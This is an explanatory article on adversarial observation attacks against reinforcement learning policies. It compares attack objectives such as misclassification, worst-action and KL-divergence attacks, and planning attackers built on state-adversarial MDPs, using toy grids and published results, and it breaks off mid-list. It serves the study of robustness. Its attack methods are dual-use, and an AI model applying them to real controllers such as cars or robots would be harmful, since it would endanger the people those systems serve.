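# Attacks on reinforcement learning policies: is lowering expected discounted return the right measure of effectiveness?

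## What does it mean to attack a policy and lower its return?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Researchers have trained such policies to play Atari games and Go, to control robots and to drive cars. An adversarial attack on a policy is a deliberate and usually small change to its input that makes the agent act badly.

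To rank such attacks, we need a measure of how badly the agent does. Much of the literature uses the expected discounted return, which is roughly the total reward the agent can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. By this measure, an attack is stronger the more it lowers the return. Whether this is the right measure depends on what the return adds up and on what we mean by "the best attack is the one that lowers return most", which can mean at least three things.

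### A grid with gold and a bomb

Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, run some of their attacks in a five-by-five grid, which is small enough to work through by hand. At each step the agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. One cell holds gold, which gives a reward of +10, and another holds a bomb, which gives −10. Every other step gives −1. An episode (a single run from start to finish) ends when the agent reaches the gold or the bomb, or after 1,000 steps. The gold and the bomb lie at opposite ends of the same line of cells, for example at the top and bottom of one column.

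A world like this is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (the cells), a set of actions (the four moves), a rule that gives the probability of each next state after a given action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Now take a policy that knows the shortest way to the gold. From the bottom row it goes up one cell. From anywhere else it moves sideways into the gold's column and then straight up. Put the agent on the cell just left of the bomb. The gold is five moves away, so the agent collects −1 four times and then +10. Its return, with γ = 1, is 6. In general the expected discounted return of a policy π is

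$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t, T is the number of steps in the episode, and the expectation averages over whatever chance there is in the world and in the policy. (This grid has none.) With γ = 0.9 the same walk is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 + 6.561, or about 3.1. Training is a search for the policy with the highest J.

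Two related quantities turn up all over the literature on attacks. The state value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts in state s and follows π. The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the same thing for an agent that first takes action a and follows π only afterwards:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

On the cell beside the bomb, again with γ = 1, going up has an action value of 6. Going down has a value of 5 because the agent bumps into the wall and wastes a step. Going left has a value of 4 because the agent must later undo that step. Going right has a value of −10. Three of the four actions are therefore suboptimal, but going down lowers the return by only 1 and going left by 2, while going right lowers it by 16.

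Venkatesh and colleagues trained agents by standard Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action and then always takes the action with the highest value. These agents averaged a return of 7.35 on this grid when nobody interfered.

### From images to policies

The attack techniques come from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change to a picture could make a deep network misclassify it. The same altered picture could also fool a second network trained on different data. Such inputs are called adversarial examples. To define "hardly perceptible", researchers set a perturbation budget ε, which is very often the largest amount by which any single pixel may change.

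A description of an attack also has to specify what the attacker knows. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines a white-box attack as one whose attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. Such an attacker can still compute a perturbation on their own model and rely on it to work on the target too. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST gives the main reason for making it, which is to test a system against the worst case.

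With white-box access the attacker can compute a gradient, which shows for every pixel whether raising it would raise the network's loss, the number that training tries to keep small. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

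Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can encode, was enough to change a large network's answer on a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the number of input dimensions. If an input has n dimensions and the weights on them have average size m, changing each dimension by ε can shift a linear model's output by εmn, and an image has many thousands of dimensions.

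Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α. After each one it pulls the image back inside the set S of allowed perturbations:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{k},y)\right)\right)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a search for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept reaching very similar loss values, so they conjecture that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD.

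The loss for attacking a classifier is obvious because every picture has a correct label, but a policy has no labels. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to try adversarial examples on trained policies at test time. They assumed that the policy was good at its task, treated its preferred action as the correct label, and applied FGSM as before. In Pong, a perturbed frame that was identical to the original when stored as an 8-bit image made the agent miss the ball and lose the point. Across four Atari games and three training algorithms, an ε of 0.001 in many cases cut performance by half or more.

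There is a mismatch in that study which the later literature inherited. Huang and colleagues aimed their perturbations at the action, but they scored the damage by return, averaged over ten runs. (They left out the discount, too, so the number they reported is not quite the one that training usually maximises.)

Choosing an attack to change the agent's action is different from scoring it by return, because some changed actions in the grid lower the return more than others. A wrong move puts the agent on a different cell, and it has to continue from there, whereas misclassifying one picture has no effect on the next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this compounding of perturbations along the trajectory as the main contrast with supervised learning. Perturbations don't always compound, though. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial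 Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a false observation affects the rest of the episode, and therefore the return, only if it changes what the agent does.

### What the attacker may change

The usual threat model (the statement of what an attacker can do) takes a policy that has finished training, the victim, and holds it fixed. At step t the environment is in a true state $s_t$. The attacker sees that state and hands the victim an altered observation $\tilde{s}_t$, which must lie within the budget:

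$$\tilde{s}_t\in B_{\varepsilon}(s_t)$$

The victim picks its action from the perturbed observation $\tilde{s}_t$, but the environment moves on from the true state $s_t$, and the reward depends on $s_t$ and the action taken. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalises this setting as the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It gives the example of a car that plans its route from a false GPS position and drives into a wall. The attack changes only the position the car observes, so all of the loss comes from the victim's own choice of action. Attackers can also alter the agent's actions, the environment's dynamics or the training data, and *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys such attacks.

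On the grid, the attacker can report either the true cell or one next to it without exceeding the budget. Even this allows two quite different attacks on the shortest-way policy.

The agent again starts on the cell left of the bomb, but the attacker reports that it is on the cell above. The policy moves right from that reported cell, towards the gold's column, so the agent moves right. From its true position, this takes it onto the bomb, so a single false report lowers the return from 6 to −10.

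Alternatively, the attacker leaves the agent alone while it goes up and then right, into the gold's column. The attacker then reports the cell to the left of the true one, so the agent moves right, out of the column. Next, the attacker reports the true cell, and the agent moves back left. The attacker repeats this, with a false report at every second step, until the 1,000 steps run out. The agent never touches the bomb, and its return is −1,000.

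Something like this loop seems to have happened in the experiments. Venkatesh and colleagues trained attackers against their agents, and the average return of standard Q-learning fell from 7.35 to about −612. When they took each agent's worst result across everything they had tried, the average was about −969. The penalty for a bomb is ten points, so returns that low can only come from agents that wander for hundreds of steps.

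### Three readings of one claim

Schott and colleagues write that the general goal of any attack is to reduce the agent's performance, but their survey sorts attacks by objective. Some maximise the difference between the clean and the attacked action, some minimise the victim's reward, and some maximise a reward that the attacker has designed. If all of these count as attacks, the claim that the most effective attack lowers return most needs clarification.

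"Most effective" may simply mean "lowers return most" by definition. Zhang and colleagues use this definition when they call an adversary optimal, or strongest, if it minimises a fixed policy's total expected reward. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, argues for the same definition, reasoning that attackers should minimise return because training maximises it. The usage persists in software for testing policies, where *Gimitest* (2026) describes the aim of adversarial testing as undermining a policy's performance, for example by reducing the reward it accumulates in an episode.

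Experiments can't refute a definition, but we can argue about whether it fits what attackers and defenders care about and whether it picks out one definite thing. The grid gives some reason for caution on the second point, because anyone who adopts the definition has to accept that which attack is stronger can depend on the discount factor γ. Sending the agent onto the bomb at the first step yields −10 whatever γ is. The endless loop yields roughly −1/(1 − γ), which is about −100 at γ = 0.99, −10 at γ = 0.9 and −5 at γ = 0.8. So the loop is the stronger attack when γ is above 0.9 and the bomb is stronger when γ is below it, even though the grid, the victim and the budget are the same.

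The sentence may instead be an empirical claim about methods, that attacks optimised to lower return reduce it more than attacks that only change actions. A perfect return-minimising attack could never do worse than another attack, so the claim is interesting only because real attackers optimise imperfectly. Testing it requires comparing both kinds of attack on the same victim, with the same budget and comparable access and effort.

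A continuous version of the grid, in which the agent moves half a unit at a time, provides an example of such evidence. Venkatesh and colleagues ran a ten-step PGD attack there, designed to push standard Q-learning agents off their preferred action. It changed the greedy action on 28% of the states visited, but the average return hardly moved, from 4.08 to 4.06. An attacker trained on the victim's negated reward lowered the return to −18.12. A third attack, which needed no training, tried 32 false observations at each step and kept the one that led to the lowest action value. It lowered the return to −20.75. The spread across the ten agents was about 9 or 10 points for each of the last two attacks, so the gap between them means little, but both returns were more than 22 points below the return under PGD, a gap much larger than that spread.

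Training an attacker on return can also fail. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an attacker can learn nothing from the reward until the pole falls. In four of five training runs against one defended agent, attackers trained on return never ended an episode. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore trained other attackers on a substitute reward that grows as the pole tilts and the cart drifts, because this looked like a better way to lower return.

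Finally, the sentence may be a claim that the lowest return is the most harmful outcome an attacker can cause. In the grid example with γ = 1, the attack that sets off the bomb scores −10 and the one that keeps the agent shuffling between two cells scores −1,000. If the bomb stands for a real explosion, most people would consider the first attack worse. One could reply that the designer made the bomb's penalty too small, and that a reward of −2,000 would correct the ranking. That seems right, but it means the claim holds only to the extent that the reward function sensibly penalizes everything an attacker could damage, and reward functions are mostly written to teach a task.

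Testing the claim about harm therefore requires evidence other than returns, such as collisions, broken speed limits, or behaviour that the attacker chose in advance. Some recent work already separates the two kinds of measurement. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark for attacks and defences, lists safety metrics such as environment-specific violations separately from drops in return. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) distinguishes attacks directed at safety from those that maximise the change in the policy's output. A single well-documented attack that breaks a safety limit while return holds steady would count against the claim about harm but would not affect the claim about methods.

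## Is making a policy choose the wrong action enough?

Huang and colleagues chose perturbations that would change the agent's action and then measured how far the return fell. This approach works well if wrong actions reliably lower the return. A small made-up problem helps show when they do.

The victim starts in state 1. Action G gives a reward of 10 and action D gives 2, and both end the episode. Action E gives 5 and leads to state 2, where "cross" gives 4, "wait" gives 3 and "fall" gives −20, and all three end the episode. The victim would pick "cross" in state 2, so with γ = 0.9 the action value of E is 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6. The value of G is 10 and that of D is 2, so the victim picks G and gets a return of 10. Suppose that the attacker can cause any switch of action within the budget, although real attackers often can't.

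The simplest attacks are one-step attacks, in which the attacker chooses each perturbation separately, without planning for later steps. They differ in what the attacker tries to achieve at each step.

### Any action but the preferred one

Huang and colleagues took the misclassification objective over from image recognition. The attacker looks for the allowed observation that makes the preferred action as unlikely as possible:

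$$\tilde{s}_t=\arg\min_{\tilde{s}\in B_{\varepsilon}(s_t)}\pi(a^{+}\mid\tilde{s}),\qquad a^{+}=\arg\max_a\pi(a\mid s_t)$$

Minimising this probability is the same as maximising −log π(a⁺ | s̃), the standard loss for a classifier whose correct label is a⁺.

The method needs a policy that outputs probabilities, but one of the study's three training algorithms, the deep Q-network (DQN), doesn't produce one. It estimates a value for each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. A tiny change to the pixels usually doesn't change which action that is, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to choose a perturbation. Huang and colleagues therefore applied a softmax to the values, which turns values Q into probabilities proportional to e^Q. They used these probabilities only to compute the perturbation, and the agent still played deterministically.

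The attack often cut undiscounted return by half or more in Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. The policies were trained with DQN, or with TRPO or A3C, which learn action probabilities directly. The DQN policies were the most vulnerable. So in these games, pushing the agent off its preferred action was often enough to lower its score substantially. These results don't show whether an attack with a different objective would have lowered it further.

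In the two-state problem, an attacker with this objective succeeds in state 1 by causing D or E, and in state 2 by causing "wait" or "fall". The victim's return is 2 after D, 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7 after E and then "wait", and 5 − 18 = −13 after E and then "fall". All three outcomes count as complete success, because the victim took a wrong action every time it had to choose.

The mildest of these outcomes is probably the most common. If an agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, the easiest action to switch it to is usually the one with the second-highest, which is E in state 1 and "wait" in state 2. Across states, the misclassification attack tends to succeed most easily where the policy's two best actions have nearly equal values, and there the switch barely lowers the expected return.

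This may explain why a PGD attack in Venkatesh and colleagues' continuous grid changed 28% of the actions but left the average return unchanged. In the open part of a grid, going up and then right is as good as going right and then up, so many changes of action don't affect the return. Venkatesh and colleagues instead attribute the attack's weakness to how few actions it changed. In states where some false observation would have changed the action, PGD found one only 47% of the time. Both explanations could be right, but 28% is a lot of actions to change with no visible effect on return.

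Researchers still use the objective as a baseline. For example, *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares its new black-box attacks with a white-box attack that uses this objective.

### The worst action

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, object that making the best action less likely doesn't necessarily make the worst action more likely. They define an attack as a perturbation that raises the probability of the action with the lowest action value in the current state:

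$$\tilde{s}_t=\arg\max_{\tilde{s}\in B_{\varepsilon}(s_t)}\pi(a^{-}\mid\tilde{s}),\qquad a^{-}=\arg\min_a Q(s_t,a)$$

They point out that this goal has no counterpart in image recognition. An attack on a classifier succeeds when the image is assigned to any wrong class, and there is no "worst" image, whereas an agent does have a worst action. This overstates the contrast a little, since mistaking a stop sign for a speed-limit sign is surely worse than mistaking it for a give-way sign. But someone has to supply that ranking for a classifier, while an agent trained by Q-learning has already estimated how its actions rank.

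Pattanaik and colleagues also prove a theorem about which loss to use. If the target distribution puts all its weight on the worst action, a⁻, the cross-entropy between it and the policy is −log π(a⁻ | s̃), so minimising the cross-entropy maximises the probability of that action. This follows from the definition in a couple of lines, and it shows only that the loss fits the definition, not that the definition picks out the most damaging attack.

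In the two-state problem, the worst action in state 1 is D, so this attacker reduces the return to 2 by changing only one action. Two successful misclassifications leave a much higher return of 7.7.

To test the idea, Pattanaik and colleagues attacked agents trained by a variant of DQN in CartPole and in Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. They compared four attacks:

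- *Random sampling* tries a number of random perturbations and keeps the one that triggers the action with the lowest value.
- *Gradient-based sampling* does the same, but draws its candidates along the gradient of the worst-action loss.
- *Gradient descent* follows the gradient for the same number of steps and keeps whatever observation it ends on.
- *Huang's attack* uses the misclassification loss.

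Gradient-based sampling lowered the reward most, followed by random sampling, and both beat the other two.

Checking candidates against the action values explains this ranking better than the worst-action loss does. The two most effective attacks both looked up the value of the action that each candidate would trigger and kept the candidate with the lowest value, while the other two made no such check. Random sampling beat plain gradient descent without using the worst-action loss at all. So much of the advantage over Huang's attack may come from this check. An attacker who makes it isn't strictly raising the probability of one particular action either, because if the worst action is out of reach, the attacker settles for the worst one within reach.

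Both versions depend on accurate action values. Pattanaik and colleagues assume that training has brought these close to optimal, but they admit that nobody has proved this for neural networks in general. Their method for continuous actions, such as motor forces, also had an error. In this method, the attacker follows the gradient of the critic, a second network that estimates action values. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the method valued the triggered action in the falsely observed state s̃, although the agent takes that action in its true state s. The quantity to minimise is therefore Q(s, π(s̃)), and they found the corrected attack more successful.

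### The largest change of action

Even the corrected attack has drawbacks, according to Zhang and colleagues. If the critic is poor, its gradient points the attacker in the wrong direction. Some popular training methods, such as PPO, learn only a state value V(s), not action values. Minimising V(s̃) yields an observation that looks like a bad situation, but it won't necessarily make the agent act badly.

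The maximal action difference attack, which Zhang and colleagues propose instead, needs only the policy. The attacker pushes the distribution over actions as far as possible from the original one:

$$\tilde{s}_t=\arg\max_{\tilde{s}\in B_{\varepsilon}(s_t)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})\right)$$

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical. For a robot whose policy outputs a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed covariance Σ, the attacker maximises a weighted squared distance between the two means:

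$$\left(\mu(s_t)-\mu(\tilde{s})\right)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\left(\mu(s_t)-\mu(\tilde{s})\right)$$

The motivation is a theorem that limits how much return an attacker can take away. Let $\tilde{V}$ be the value of the policy under the strongest attack, and let $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions. Then

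$$\max_s\left\{V_{\pi}(s)-\tilde{V}(s)\right\}\le\alpha\,\max_s\max_{\tilde{s}\in B_{\varepsilon}(s)}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde{s})\right)$$

$$\alpha=2\left[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right]R_{\max}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of a single reward. If no allowed perturbation can change the action probabilities much, no attacker can lower the return much.

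That is a good reason for a defender to keep the distance small, but a weaker reason for an attacker to make it large. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the damage, so increasing the distance raises the bound without guaranteeing any damage. The bound is also very high. With γ = 0.99, α is 19,802 times $R_{\max}$, whereas two returns can never differ by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore below that maximum difference only when the distance is below about 0.01.

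If the victim is deterministic and chooses from a short list of actions, the total variation distance is 0 when its action stays the same and 1 when it changes. Every change of action therefore scores the same, as under the misclassification objective. In the two-state problem, D and E tie in state 1, and "wait" and "fall" tie in state 2.

The objective comes into its own with continuous actions, and there the results vary a great deal. Zhang and colleagues compared it with an attack they call Robust Sarsa. For this attack they first train a fresh estimate of the victim's action values, with a penalty that stops the estimate from jumping when the action changes slightly, and then look for the observation that triggers the lowest-valued action. These are the average rewards of undefended PPO agents controlling three simulated walking or hopping bodies:

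| Body | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,469 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Humanoid the two attacks are about equally effective, given that results for each have a spread of more than 400 points across episodes. On Walker2d the attack that changed the action most reduced the agent's reward by 3%, while the attack guided by action values reduced it by 80%. A walking body can presumably stay upright through many large errors in its joints and still fall because of a particular one.

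More recent experiments measured both how much an attack changes an agent's action distribution and how much reward the agent loses. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked DreamerV3, an agent that acts on an internal summary of what it has seen so far. On a simulated walking task, maximal action difference shifted the action distribution by a KL divergence of 0.753 and reduced the reward by 1.84%. Another published attack shifted it by almost the same amount, 0.775, but reduced the reward by 18.79%.

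Their most informative comparison keeps the attack method fixed and changes only what it minimises. Perturbations that lowered the critic's estimate of long-run value shifted the actions by 1.130 and reduced the reward by 26.07%. Perturbations that lowered the agent's prediction of its immediate reward shifted the actions by 1.054 and reduced the reward by only 4.84%. Each figure is an average over only five episodes, but the size of the shifts can't easily explain a fivefold difference in damage, because the shifts were nearly equal. The more damaging version lowered the estimated value of the false observation, which Zhang and colleagues advise against, so their warning doesn't always hold. In Pong, however, the maximal action difference attack reduced the score by two thirds and ranked second among six attacks.

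The attack needs no critic and is easy to run, so it remains a standard baseline, for example in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

### The lowest expected action value

Wang wants to minimise the return itself, but doing so over a whole episode is a reinforcement learning problem of its own, and attackers generally can't practise in the victim's training environment. Wang therefore settles for minimising the expected action value at each step:

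$$\tilde{s}_t=\arg\min_{\tilde{s}\in B_{\varepsilon}(s_t)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde{s})\,Q(s_t,a)$$

The false observation changes the action probabilities but not the action values, which depend on the true state. Unlike the worst-action objective, this one accounts for every action, so the attacker benefits from moving probability from a good action to a mediocre one.

The attacker may not know Q, and Wang's main result is a way to do without it. Suppose that the policy's probabilities are a softmax of its action values, so that for some positive number μ

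$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\mu}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\mu}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives Q(s,a) = μ log π(a | s) + μ log Z. Put this into the sum that the attacker wants to minimise. The perturbed probabilities add up to 1, so

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde{s})\,Q(s,a)=\mu\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde{s})\log\pi(a\mid s)+\mu\log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on s̃. The sum on the right is the negative of the cross-entropy between the perturbed and the original policy. Minimising the expected action value is therefore the same as maximising

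$$-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde{s})\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

which the attacker can compute from the policy alone. In effect, the attacker reads the policy's low probabilities as a list of bad actions and pushes the agent towards them.

The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on the softmax assumption. Wang derives the softmax by finding the action probabilities that maximise the expected action value while keeping the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, above some minimum. Without that minimum, the best policy puts all its probability on the best action, so every other action has probability zero and the policy doesn't show which of them is worst.

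State 2 shows how demanding the assumption is. With μ = 1, the softmax gives "cross" a probability of 0.73, "wait" 0.27 and "fall" about 3 in 100 billion. A trained network is unlikely to learn such a precise probability for an action it almost never tries. If it gives "cross" 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each, the cross-entropy is the same for "wait" as for "fall", although the victim loses one point by waiting and 24 by falling. If "wait" has the lower probability, the attacker will prefer it. Wang writes that policies are often optimal by the time of testing, but a policy can be optimal in the sense that it nearly always chooses the best action and still rank its bad actions poorly.

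Wang tested the attack on PPO agents in three Atari games. All the attacks used seven steps of PGD and could change each pixel by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, about sixteen times the limit in Huang's study (ε = 0.001). Each figure below averages 2,500 episodes with undefended agents.

| Perturbation | Boxing | Space Invaders | Carnival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 2,836 | 4,387 |
| Random | 99 | 2,846 | 4,389 |
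| Misclassification | 11 | 133 | 766 |
| Worst action | −9 | 68 | 524 |
| Cross-entropy | −6 | 63 | 542 |

Random noise of the same size had no effect, so the damage depends on the direction of the perturbation. Misclassification was the weakest of the three deliberate attacks in every game, but it still removed 83% of the score in Carnival, compared with 88% for the other two. Wang calls the cross-entropy attack the most efficient, but on these agents it was the strongest only in Space Invaders, by 5 points.

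The comparison doesn't quite test the objective that Pattanaik and colleagues proposed. Wang ran the worst-action attack without using action values, arguing that the softmax relation makes them unnecessary. The attack therefore chooses its "worst" action from the policy's own probabilities, and if those rank the bad actions wrongly, both attacks become less effective.

Wang's case is stronger for defended agents, whose training included perturbed observations. Across three defences and three games, the cross-entropy attack gave the lowest return in seven of the nine combinations. The clearest gap was in Space Invaders, where agents attacked only in a later phase of training scored 1,975 under the cross-entropy attack, 2,148 under misclassification and 2,250 under the worst-action attack.

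Misclassification also beat the worst-action attack in seven of the nine, though once by only a hundredth of a point. This reverses the order for undefended agents, and a likely reason is that the attacker can't force every change of action within its budget. Against a hardened policy, it may only raise the probability of the worst action from 0.1% to 1%, which has almost no effect. Using the same budget to make the best action less likely at least produces some mediocre moves.

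### Thinking one step further

All of these attackers overlook the best attack in the two-state problem, which is to cause E and then "fall".

| Attack | State 1 | State 2 | Return, γ = 0.9 | Undiscounted return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | G | | 10 | 10 |
| Misclassification, mildest case | E | wait | 7.7 | 8 |
| Worst action | D | | 2 | 2 |
| Planning | E | fall | −13 | −15 |

A misclassification attacker could find this sequence by chance, but an attacker who looks for low action values never will. E has an action value of 8.6 because the definition assumes that the victim follows its own policy afterwards and therefore crosses. But the attacker can attack again in state 2. If it does, E is worth −13, which makes it by far the worst action in state 1.

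Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, make this point in general. They note that "worst action" is ambiguous, because an action's value depends on the policy the agent follows afterwards. They also prove that each of the four one-step objectives can miss the attack with the lowest return for some environments and victims. Most of their examples resemble the two-state problem, in that one branch is better for the victim without interference but worse once the attacker acts there too. For misclassification, they construct a case in which no solution of the objective is the strongest attack, while for the other three they show only that some solutions are not the strongest. These are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often real tasks have this structure.

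A one-step attacker could find the best sequence by using action values that assume the attack will continue. But computing those values means solving the planning problem, which requires knowing what each action leads to. The main argument for one-step attacks is that they avoid this requirement, since they need only the victim's policy and, at most, its action values.

The planner's choice also depends on the discount factor. E followed by "fall" gives a discounted return of 5 − 20γ, and D gives 2, so the planner prefers E only when γ is above 0.15. At γ = 0.1, for example, E and "fall" give 3, so the planner, which minimises expected discounted return, chooses D, as the worst-action attacker does at any γ. Without discounting, however, E and "fall" give −15, while D still gives 2. Huang and colleagues scored attacks by undiscounted return, and by that measure the attack with the lowest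 discounted return is much the weaker of the two.

Few people train an agent with γ = 0.1, but the same switch happens at ordinary discount factors when the damage comes late. Wang's agents used γ = 0.99. Suppose the agent reaches state 2 only after a long stretch of steps with no reward, so that "fall" comes n steps after E. The discounted return of the sequence is then 5 − 20 × 0.99ⁿ, which is more than 2 once n reaches 189. Episodes in the *CIVA* experiments last 1,000 steps, so a delay of that length is not unusual.

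## How is the perturbation that lowers return most found?

An attacker who plans ahead, as the two-state problem requires, faces the same difficulty as any reinforcement learning agent. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that if the victim is fixed, the attacker's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the methods that train agents can also train attackers.

### How the victim becomes part of the environment

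A state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) is an ordinary Markov decision process, with rewards R(s, a, s′) and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a), plus a budget for the attacker. For each state s, the budget is a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the victim. An attacker is a function ν that picks an observation ν(s) from B(s).

Consider a single step from the attacker's side. The victim's action depends only on the observation s̃ that the attacker shows it, and the next state depends only on that action and the true state s. Summing over the victim's actions gives

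$$\hat{p}(s'\mid s,\tilde{s})=\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde{s})\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

This is a transition rule like any other, except that the observation s̃ stands where the action used to be. The victim has become part of the mechanism that turns the attacker's choice into the next state. The attacker earns −r whenever the victim earns r, so its expected reward is

$$\hat{R}(s,\tilde{s})=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde{s})\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$$

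The attacker receives a penalty for any observation outside B(s), large enough that no later gain could offset it, which enforces the budget. The attacker's decision process has the same states and γ as the original. Its return is the negative of the victim's return, so its optimal policy is the attack that lowers the victim's expected discounted return most.

The merger works only if the victim is fixed and has no memory. If the victim's next action depended on earlier observations as well as s̃, the attacker would have to include the victim's memory in the state.

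Standard theory now settles whether a strongest attack exists. Under mild conditions, a Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and is the best one from every state at once. So some attacker minimises the victim's value from every starting state, and it doesn't need to randomise. It doesn't need a memory either, because the current state already contains everything that affects the future. For this victim, this budget and this γ, no other attacker can bring the expected discounted return any lower. The value $\tilde{V}$ under that attack satisfies

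$$\tilde{V}(s)=\min_{\tilde{s}\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid\tilde{s})\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

One-step attacks that rely on the victim's own action values use $V^{\pi}$ in place of the $\tilde{V}$ in this equation, so they miss the best attack in the two-state problem.

If there are few enough states to list, an attacker can solve the equation by starting from any guess for $\tilde{V}$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Zhang and colleagues prove that each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, that error falls to a hundredth of its original size within 459 sweeps.

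Their smallest example has three states in a ring. At each step the victim can stay where it is or move to the next state. It gets a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, the best policy leaves state 1 and then stays put, for a return of 100. Suppose the attacker can show the victim any state. It shows state 2 when the victim is in state 1, so the victim stays, and shows state 1 when the victim is in state 2 or 3, so the victim moves. The return is then 0 from any starting state. A victim that ignores its observations and chooses each action with probability 1/2 gets an expected return of 50, whether or not it is attacked.

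The same example shows that the defender's problem is harder than the attacker's. A victim that always stays gets 100 from states 2 and 3 even under attack, but 0 from state 1. To get more than 0 from state 1, the victim must sometimes move when it observes state 1. But then the attacker can show it state 1 while it is in state 2 or 3, and its return from there drops below 100. So no memoryless policy is best from every state under attack, although there is a best attack on any given policy.

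### An exact policy that fails

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests whether such attacks merely exploit the quirks of neural networks, using a small grid and an agent with no network. The agent's policy is a table with one entry per cell, computed exactly by policy iteration. Reaching the target earns +1 and ends the game, while each encounter with a trap earns −1. The attacker may show the agent a neighbouring cell instead of the true one, and γ is 0.9 for both the agent and the attacker.

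Without an attacker, the agent easily reaches the target. With the attacker that solves the merged process, it repeatedly runs into a trap and never reaches the target. The policy makes no error about any cell, so the weakness lies in the policy itself. An optimal policy only has to be right when the observation is right, and nothing in its training penalises an action that would be disastrous one cell further on. Memory helps a great deal, and a controller with eight internal memory states collected close to the full reward against the same fixed attacker.

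Zhang and colleagues report the agent's reward under attack as minus infinity. This must be the undiscounted sum, because at γ = 0.9 an endless run of −1 rewards adds up to only −10, as in the grid with the bomb. Without discounting, every attack that keeps the agent hitting traps forever gives a return of minus infinity, however rarely the agent hits one. With discounting, an attack that causes a collision at every second step lowers the return by about 5.3, so it is clearly stronger than one that causes a collision at every tenth step, which lowers it by about 1.5.

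### Learning the attack by trial and error

Solving the equation exactly requires a list of all states and full knowledge of the transition probabilities. When the attacker has neither, it can learn from experience, as the victim did. The method that Zhang and colleagues propose has come to be known as SA-RL, and it repeats these steps:

1. The attacker's neural network reads the true state s and outputs a perturbation Δ.
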